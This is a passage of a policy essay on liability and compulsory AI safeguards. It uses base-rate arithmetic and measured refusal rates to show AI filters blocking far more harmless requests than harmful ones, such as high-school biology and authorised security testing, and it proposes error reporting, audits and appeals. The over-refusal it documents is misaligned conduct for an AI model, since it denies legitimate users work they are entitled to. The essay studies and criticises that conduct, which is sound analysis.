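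**Strict liability** makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. In many places, Kahn explains, the owner of a tiger is responsible for anyone it hurts. If the same rule applied to AI, victims would not have to prove what a developer knew and why it delayed a safeguard, which is difficult without the developer's internal messages. They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

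Under strict liability, a developer gains less from adding a safeguard than it would under a negligence rule, because it still pays if the safeguard fails. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI. A developer can't control what strangers do with a model they have downloaded, so the safest choice might be not to publish it. Kahn adds that AI companies might also move into their customers' businesses, where they would presumably have more control over how people used their models.

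**Compulsory insurance** addresses the timing of penalties, because a company must pay the premium before it serves its first customer. As Shavell showed, insurance encourages care only if the premium reflects how careful the company is. Insurers could probably learn to price common harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot. But they have no record of losses from an AI catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

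**Phased duties** appeal to legislators who don't yet know which safeguards work. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for proof can leave people exposed. Bova and colleagues add that governments often don't understand a technology's risks until it is too well established to control easily. Copyright legislators could wait, and the EU directive came 12 years after Content ID. Waiting that long with AI could allow harm that no later law could undo.

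Politics also encourages gradual rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on measures such as transparency laws because these seemed to be "all that was possible".

A duty that begins when a company reaches a particular size, rather than on a particular date, preserves the advantage of launching without a safeguard. Such a duty would change nothing in the worked example, because the winner already adds the safeguard once its position is secure. It would help more with a company such as Meta, which had market power for years before making teenagers' accounts private by default.

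A fixed compliance date gives companies no such reason to stay small, but legislators can move it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030, giving the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law dropped the audit requirement and only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Developers that expect a deadline to be delayed or dropped have less reason to prepare for it.

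## What mistakes would compulsory AI safeguards make at scale?

If the law required AI developers to block dangerous requests, even very accurate filters would probably block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. So few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon that wrongly blocking even a tiny share of other requests would produce most of the blocks.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose people send AI systems a billion requests a day, of which 10,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests stops 9,500. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, it stops about a million of them, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

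| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 10 million | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 1 million | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 9,500 | 10,000 | 49% |

In the earlier copyright example, the filter wrongly flagged 1% of lawful videos, but nearly half its flags were right because one video in a hundred infringed. Here only one request in 100,000 is harmful, so catching more of the harmful requests barely raises the share of flags that are right. Even if a filter caught all 10,000 and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, about 99% of its flags would still be wrong.

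Reviewing a million flags by hand, at one minute each, would take about 2,100 people a full eight-hour day. A second automatic check would be cheaper. If the first check wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and the second clears 99% of those, only 0.01% of harmless requests stay flagged. The second check would probably clear fewer than that, because automatic checks often make the same mistakes.

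The average also doesn't show who gets refused. If biology made up 1% of requests and accounted for all the mistakes, a filter with an overall error rate of 0.1% would refuse one harmless biology question in ten.

### Which safeguards work like Content ID?

Some AI safeguards compare content with a list of known items, a task Content ID does well. For example, a service can match pictures against fingerprints of known child abuse images. A correct match leaves little doubt that sharing the image was illegal, because almost nobody has a lawful reason to do so.

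Protected characters are harder to detect. A studio can supply pictures of its characters, much as a label supplies recordings, but an image generator makes new pictures, so the software has to recognise a likeness instead of a copy. This is closer to recognising a cover version of a song. Even a correct match leaves open the same legal questions as a Content ID match.

Biology and computer security are harder still, because no list of forbidden questions could cover them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which can't be made without growing the germ they protect against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask the same question in the same words, and a filter can't tell them apart, just as Content ID can't recognise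 fair use.

Computer security has the same problem. When companies hire people to break into their systems and find the weak points, those people do much of what a criminal would do. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", which a filter usually can't see. Its original policy for Fable 5 sorted security work into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the filter was meant to do |
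|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block it until Anthropic could check who was asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching known flaws, training courses | Allow it, with some mistakes |

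"Dual use" means useful for both attack and defence. Anthropic blocks some requests it thinks are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones, and calls this a safety margin.

These categories affect what counts as a mistake. Anthropic's later documents define a false positive as a blocked use that the filter was not intended to block. Refusing an authorised break-in test is therefore not a false positive, because Anthropic meant to block such tests. The people who run them would count the refusal as a mistake.

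The EU's highest court ruled that platforms don't have to block an upload for copyright infringement if they would first need to make a legal assessment of it. An equivalent limit for AI would allow compulsory matching against known material but rule out most compulsory filtering of biology and security questions, where the gravest harms could occur. Legislators who want those filters have to accept that they rely on guesses about users' purposes.

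### How often do AI safeguards refuse harmless requests?

Measured rates run from 0% to 100%. They depend mostly on the subject and on which part of the system the researchers tested.

| Harmless material | System | Refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chemistry exam questions | Anthropic's experimental filters, January 2025 | 1.5% |
| Expert chemistry questions | The same filters | 26% |
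| High-school biology questions | Fable 5 with its filters, June 2026 | 15 of 15 |
| Virology exam questions | The same system | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security exam questions | The same system | 0 of 15 |
| Biological sequences | Claude Sonnet 5, August 2026 | 37.6% |
| Biological sequences | Claude Opus 4.8, August 2026 | 6.6% |
| Sensitive questions in seven languages | Fable 5.1 without its separate filters, September 2026 | 0% to 0.34% |

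The chemistry figures come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes AI filters that screen a chatbot's conversations. The expert questions probably looked more like dangerous ones, so the people best able to use a good answer were the most likely to be refused. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to bypass, which suggests that some of the errors will become less common as the technology improves.

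*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The system blocked 43 of them, including one about natural selection in giraffes, while the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to everyday use, because five of the eight subjects were in or near the areas the filters cover. The samples were also small, so although the system blocked no computer security questions, its true error rate in that subject could be as high as about 22%.

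But Vals AI, which independently tests AI models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI's security questions may have involved practical tasks, whereas the exam questions tested concepts. Another testing firm, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index went to a weaker model, mostly because they involved science.

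Anthropic's headline figures are far lower. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new model refused 0.34% of sensitive but harmless requests on the company's website and none when developers connected to it directly. Fable 5, which had blocked every high-school biology question in the outside test, refused 0.59% and 0.01% respectively.

Both sets of results can be right, because Anthropic ran its test without the separate filters that screen real conversations. The company discloses this, but a reader who saw only the headline figures would badly underestimate how often biology students get refused.

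The same document shows how a small change can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing another. On its website, Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 extra safety instructions. With them, the share of harmful requests it handled safely rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, while wrongful refusals rose from 0% to 0.34%. At the rates in the illustration, the model would safely handle about 490 more harmful requests a day but refuse 3.4 million more harmless ones. The change looks better in a test that includes many harmful requests.

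Better models can sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins. Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and Opus 4.8 refused 76%, but Sonnet refused almost six times as many harmless sequences as Opus did. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused essentially none of the sequences, whether toxic or harmless. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to dangerous requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and makes fewer needless refusals.

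Anthropic's evidence on cybersecurity mostly compares one model with another. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's but more than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic took the sample from real traffic and had an AI model decide which sessions were purely defensive, so any errors by that model affect the results. An earlier system card reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

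Age estimation has a very different base rate, because many users are under 18. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that estimates age from faces in 2024, the best program was wrong by about three years on average on a set of visa photographs. An error of that size would cause many 19-year-olds to be classified as under 18. This figure can't be applied directly to ChatGPT's system, which mainly judges age from how people use the service.

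In another invented example, a service has 700 million users, a tenth of them under 18. Its software recognises 90% of the minors but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. About two-thirds of the users it flags are minors, a far better rate than the weapons filter's. But the service still asks 31.5 million adults to prove their age and gives seven million minors the adult version.

### Who bears the mistakes, and can they appeal?

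A wrongful refusal mostly harms the user, but how much varies. On most of its services, Anthropic passes a blocked request to a less capable model, so a student whose question about giraffes is wrongly blocked still gets an answer. This does less harm than giving no answer, much as a copyright owner does less harm by taking a video's revenue than by blocking the video. But the outside test of Fable 5 ran through a programming tool, where each block appeared as an error, which can halt a team of AI agents working on a larger task.

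These mistakes also hurt developers. Biologists joke about Anthropic's strict filters, according to a post by Dario Amodei that Constantin reported, and competitors' sales pitches give the company a commercial reason to reduce its mistakes. In August 2026, about two months after launch, Anthropic changed the filter's rules and cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

The 85% cut is hard to interpret without the starting rate. It could mean a fall from 10% of biology requests to 1.5%, or from 50% to 7.5%. It is still a much faster correction than YouTube's users have usually seen. Video creators told EFF that they had nowhere else to go, while a frustrated biologist can try another chatbot.

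A compulsory filter would weaken this pressure, because every large developer would have to refuse similar questions. It would make it harder for dangerous people to get answers from a competitor, which is the main reason to make it compulsory, but also harder for people whose questions were refused by mistake.

Appeals are a poor remedy for a single refused question, because the user would have given up or found the answer elsewhere before anyone considered the appeal. Anthropic asks users for feedback, which can improve the filter but doesn't give the user a ruling. OpenAI offers something closer to an appeal when age is the issue. An adult can prove their age with a selfie, but this means handing over more personal information.

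A low rate of complaints about AI safeguards would be even weaker evidence of accuracy than YouTube's low dispute rate. EFF describes a music reviewer who accepts every copyright claim rather than spend months fighting, even though doing so costs the reviewer most or all of the direct income from the videos. Someone who loses one chatbot answer has much less reason to object.

AI safeguards also differ from copyright enforcement in that the AI developer writes the rule, applies it and hears the complaint. On YouTube, the company runs the system but the copyright owner makes the claim, so a dispute at least involves two parties with different interests.

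### Who gets an exemption?

Trusted-access programmes are meant to supply the context that filters lack. The developer checks who someone is and what work they do, then gives them a version with fewer restrictions. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted people and organisations.

Anthropic has separate programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply for advanced abilities on several models, and vetted organisations can use the newest version, Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to restrict Astra's most advanced security features to a group of testers at first, then widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

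These programmes can reduce the most damaging mistakes. A hospital's security team or a vaccine laboratory may have a clear need, institutional backing and a record that the developer can check. A vetted user also has something to lose by misusing the model.

But access has lagged behind the restrictions. Two months after Fable 5's release, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said biologists and chemists would still be limited to the less capable Opus models. Anthropic had only begun to enrol participants in a life sciences programme developed with the US government. It also offered grants for research into rare diseases and said projects its filters might block could be eligible for exemptions.

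The people likely to lose out resemble the small copyright owners who can't use Content ID directly. A student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a researcher in a poor country may have a good reason to ask for access but no institution that Anthropic recognises. As an example of eligibility rules, Anthropic's plan for scientists, which is separate from its vetted access, accepts applications only from heads of research groups at universities or non-profit institutions, who can then add the other members of their laboratories.

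Nationality can also affect who gets access. After the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations that the government had approved. A security researcher in another country might pose no greater risk, but could do little to change that decision.

Vetting can also let the wrong people through. The MediaMuv fraudsters reached Content ID through an approved intermediary, and a criminal could similarly get access through a careless institution or by stealing a trusted person's account. Developers therefore still need to do some monitoring of vetted users, but they can focus on unusual behaviour instead of treating every question about a virus as suspect.

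### The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule

The US already has one compulsory safeguard that covers AI-generated content. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images on request. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026) notes that the law covers AI-generated deepfakes.

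The duty to remove images took effect on 19 May 2026. A platform must remove the image and identical copies within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s notice and removal requirements enter into effect*. Finding identical copies is a matching task, so software can do it well. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) notes that platforms must make "reasonable efforts" to find them, but that the phrase's meaning is unclear.

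The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, began enforcing the rule immediately. It had already written to at least 15 large companies on 11 May, and on 20 May it warned a dozen more unnamed companies that they appeared not to be complying. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The agency also suggests that companies give victims a tracking number for each request.

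The Act gives people much weaker protection against false reports. Someone who requests a removal must sign the request and state a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. But the Act gives the uploader no right to send a counter-notice and sets no specific penalty for lying. It also shields a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. US copyright law, by contrast, lets uploaders send a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false statements.

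This gives platforms a strong reason to remove anything doubtful. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* advises companies that one complaint can establish a violation if it shows that the platform received a valid request and left the image up. If a platform thinks a request has only a 1% chance of being valid, ignoring it still carries an expected penalty of up to $531. That is far more than almost any single picture earns, and removing the picture costs practically nothing.

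For a genuine victim, that is how the law should work. More people can copy an intimate image every hour it stays online, while someone whose holiday photograph disappears for a week loses little. The danger is that people will report journalism, political satire or a competitor's pictures. The FTC (2026) set up a website for complaints about images left online and platforms with no removal process. It did not invite complaints about lawful images that platforms had taken down, so enforcement will produce much better evidence of images wrongly left up than of images wrongly removed.

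### Moonshot changed the model instead of judging users

A developer can avoid decisions about individual users by making the model less capable of harm. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, and that the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%.

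Moonshot had a particular reason to choose this method, because it planned to publish the model's weights. A company can run a filter on its own servers, but it can't make everyone who downloads a model run one. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes growing fears that AI could make hacking easier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers had found that the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks.

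Under this approach, nobody has to prove their identity or appeal against a refusal, but security professionals lose the same abilities as criminals. Exempting a trusted hospital would require a different model, because Moonshot can't restore those abilities by adjusting a setting.

The protection was also modest. Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test. The new model would have gained 57.5 points without the change and gained 48 with it, so the change removed about a sixth of the improvement. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so removing material at that stage would not have erased what K3 had already learned. General programming skill probably explains much of the remaining improvement, since someone who understands how software works can often see how to break it.

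### Does catastrophic risk justify more mistakes?

Anthropic justifies its strict filters by arguing that a biological attack could be catastrophic, while a wrongful refusal is usually a nuisance. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and warned users that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. It says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

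Anthropic did nearly the reverse of what YouTube did, starting with a crude filter that blocked too much and then relaxing it. A company can therefore launch early without postponing protection, if it is willing to annoy some of its customers.

In the illustration, a filter with an error rate of 0.1% wrongly stops about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. If each mistake costs a user a dollar's worth of time, stopping one harmful request costs about $105. Suppose that one harmful request in a million would otherwise lead to a disaster costing $1 billion. Stopping each harmful request would then be worth $1,000 on average, so the filter would be well worth using even though about 99% of the requests it stops are harmless.

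The conclusion depends heavily on an unknown probability. If only one harmful request in 100 million would lead to disaster, stopping each is worth $10 and the filter costs too much. The benefit of stopping a request also depends on whether the person gives up. If nine out of ten get the same help from another model, it falls from $1,000 to $100, slightly less than the cost. Amodei said that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. This is a reason to take the threat seriously, but we can't tell from it how many of those people could have succeeded.

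Wrongful refusals can do serious harm too. A dollar per refusal is reasonable when a student loses a minute, but too low when the refusal delays developing a medicine or fixing a flaw in a hospital's computers. Bengio and colleagues' warning about entrenching ineffective measures also applies here.

I think the argument succeeds for dangerous information that people can't easily get elsewhere. It justifies refusing some legitimate virologists until a developer can check who they are. It gives much less support to blocking high-school biology, which is in every school library, except temporarily while the developer improves the filter. It doesn't apply to copyright or most other harms that money can repair, even if the same software handles them.

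### What should a law require?

**Published error rates** should cover the whole system that people use, including any separate filters. Developers should report both kinds of mistake for each subject, because an average across subjects can hide a filter that refuses every biology question. They should also count the legitimate users they refuse on purpose as errors, because otherwise they could lower their error rates by widening their definition of danger.

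Some of these figures are easy to collect. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 flags would show whether 1% or 9% of them were right. Missed requests are much harder to measure. In the illustration, the filter misses 500 harmful requests among almost a billion that it lets through, or about one in two million, so a random sample would almost never include one. Testers have to send harmful requests themselves and count how many get through. Developers can publish the results without the test requests, since those requests might help an attacker.

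**Outside audits** are worthwhile because a developer chooses what its own tests include. The 120-question test of Fable 5 was small and simple, yet it found a problem that Anthropic's headline refusal rate didn't show. Auditors would have to repeat their tests, since a developer can change its filter at any time without releasing a new model. Chatbot conversations are also private, unlike most of what researchers study on YouTube. Auditors could do much of their work with invented requests, with strict limits on access to real ones.

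Independent appeals make sense for decisions with lasting effects, such as closing an account, removing a picture, treating an adult as a child or rejecting an application for trusted access. Someone other than the developer or the person who reported the content should decide the appeal within a fixed time. The platform should keep an intimate image hidden during the appeal, because wrongly restoring it could do permanent harm. Disputes over news and political material should get a faster decision.

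**Penalties for abuse** should apply to people who knowingly send false reports, as they do in copyright law. Congress could add such a penalty to the Take It Down Act without weakening the 48-hour removal deadline that genuine victims rely on. The penalty should cover only deliberate dishonesty, so that a frightened person does not risk a fine for an honest mistake. Organisations that misuse trusted access should lose it.

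Developers and platforms also need incentives to avoid both kinds of mistake. A regulator could cap the rate of wrongful refusals for each subject, with a higher cap where the danger is catastrophic. It could then lower the caps as filters improve, which would stop crude launch-day filters from becoming permanent.
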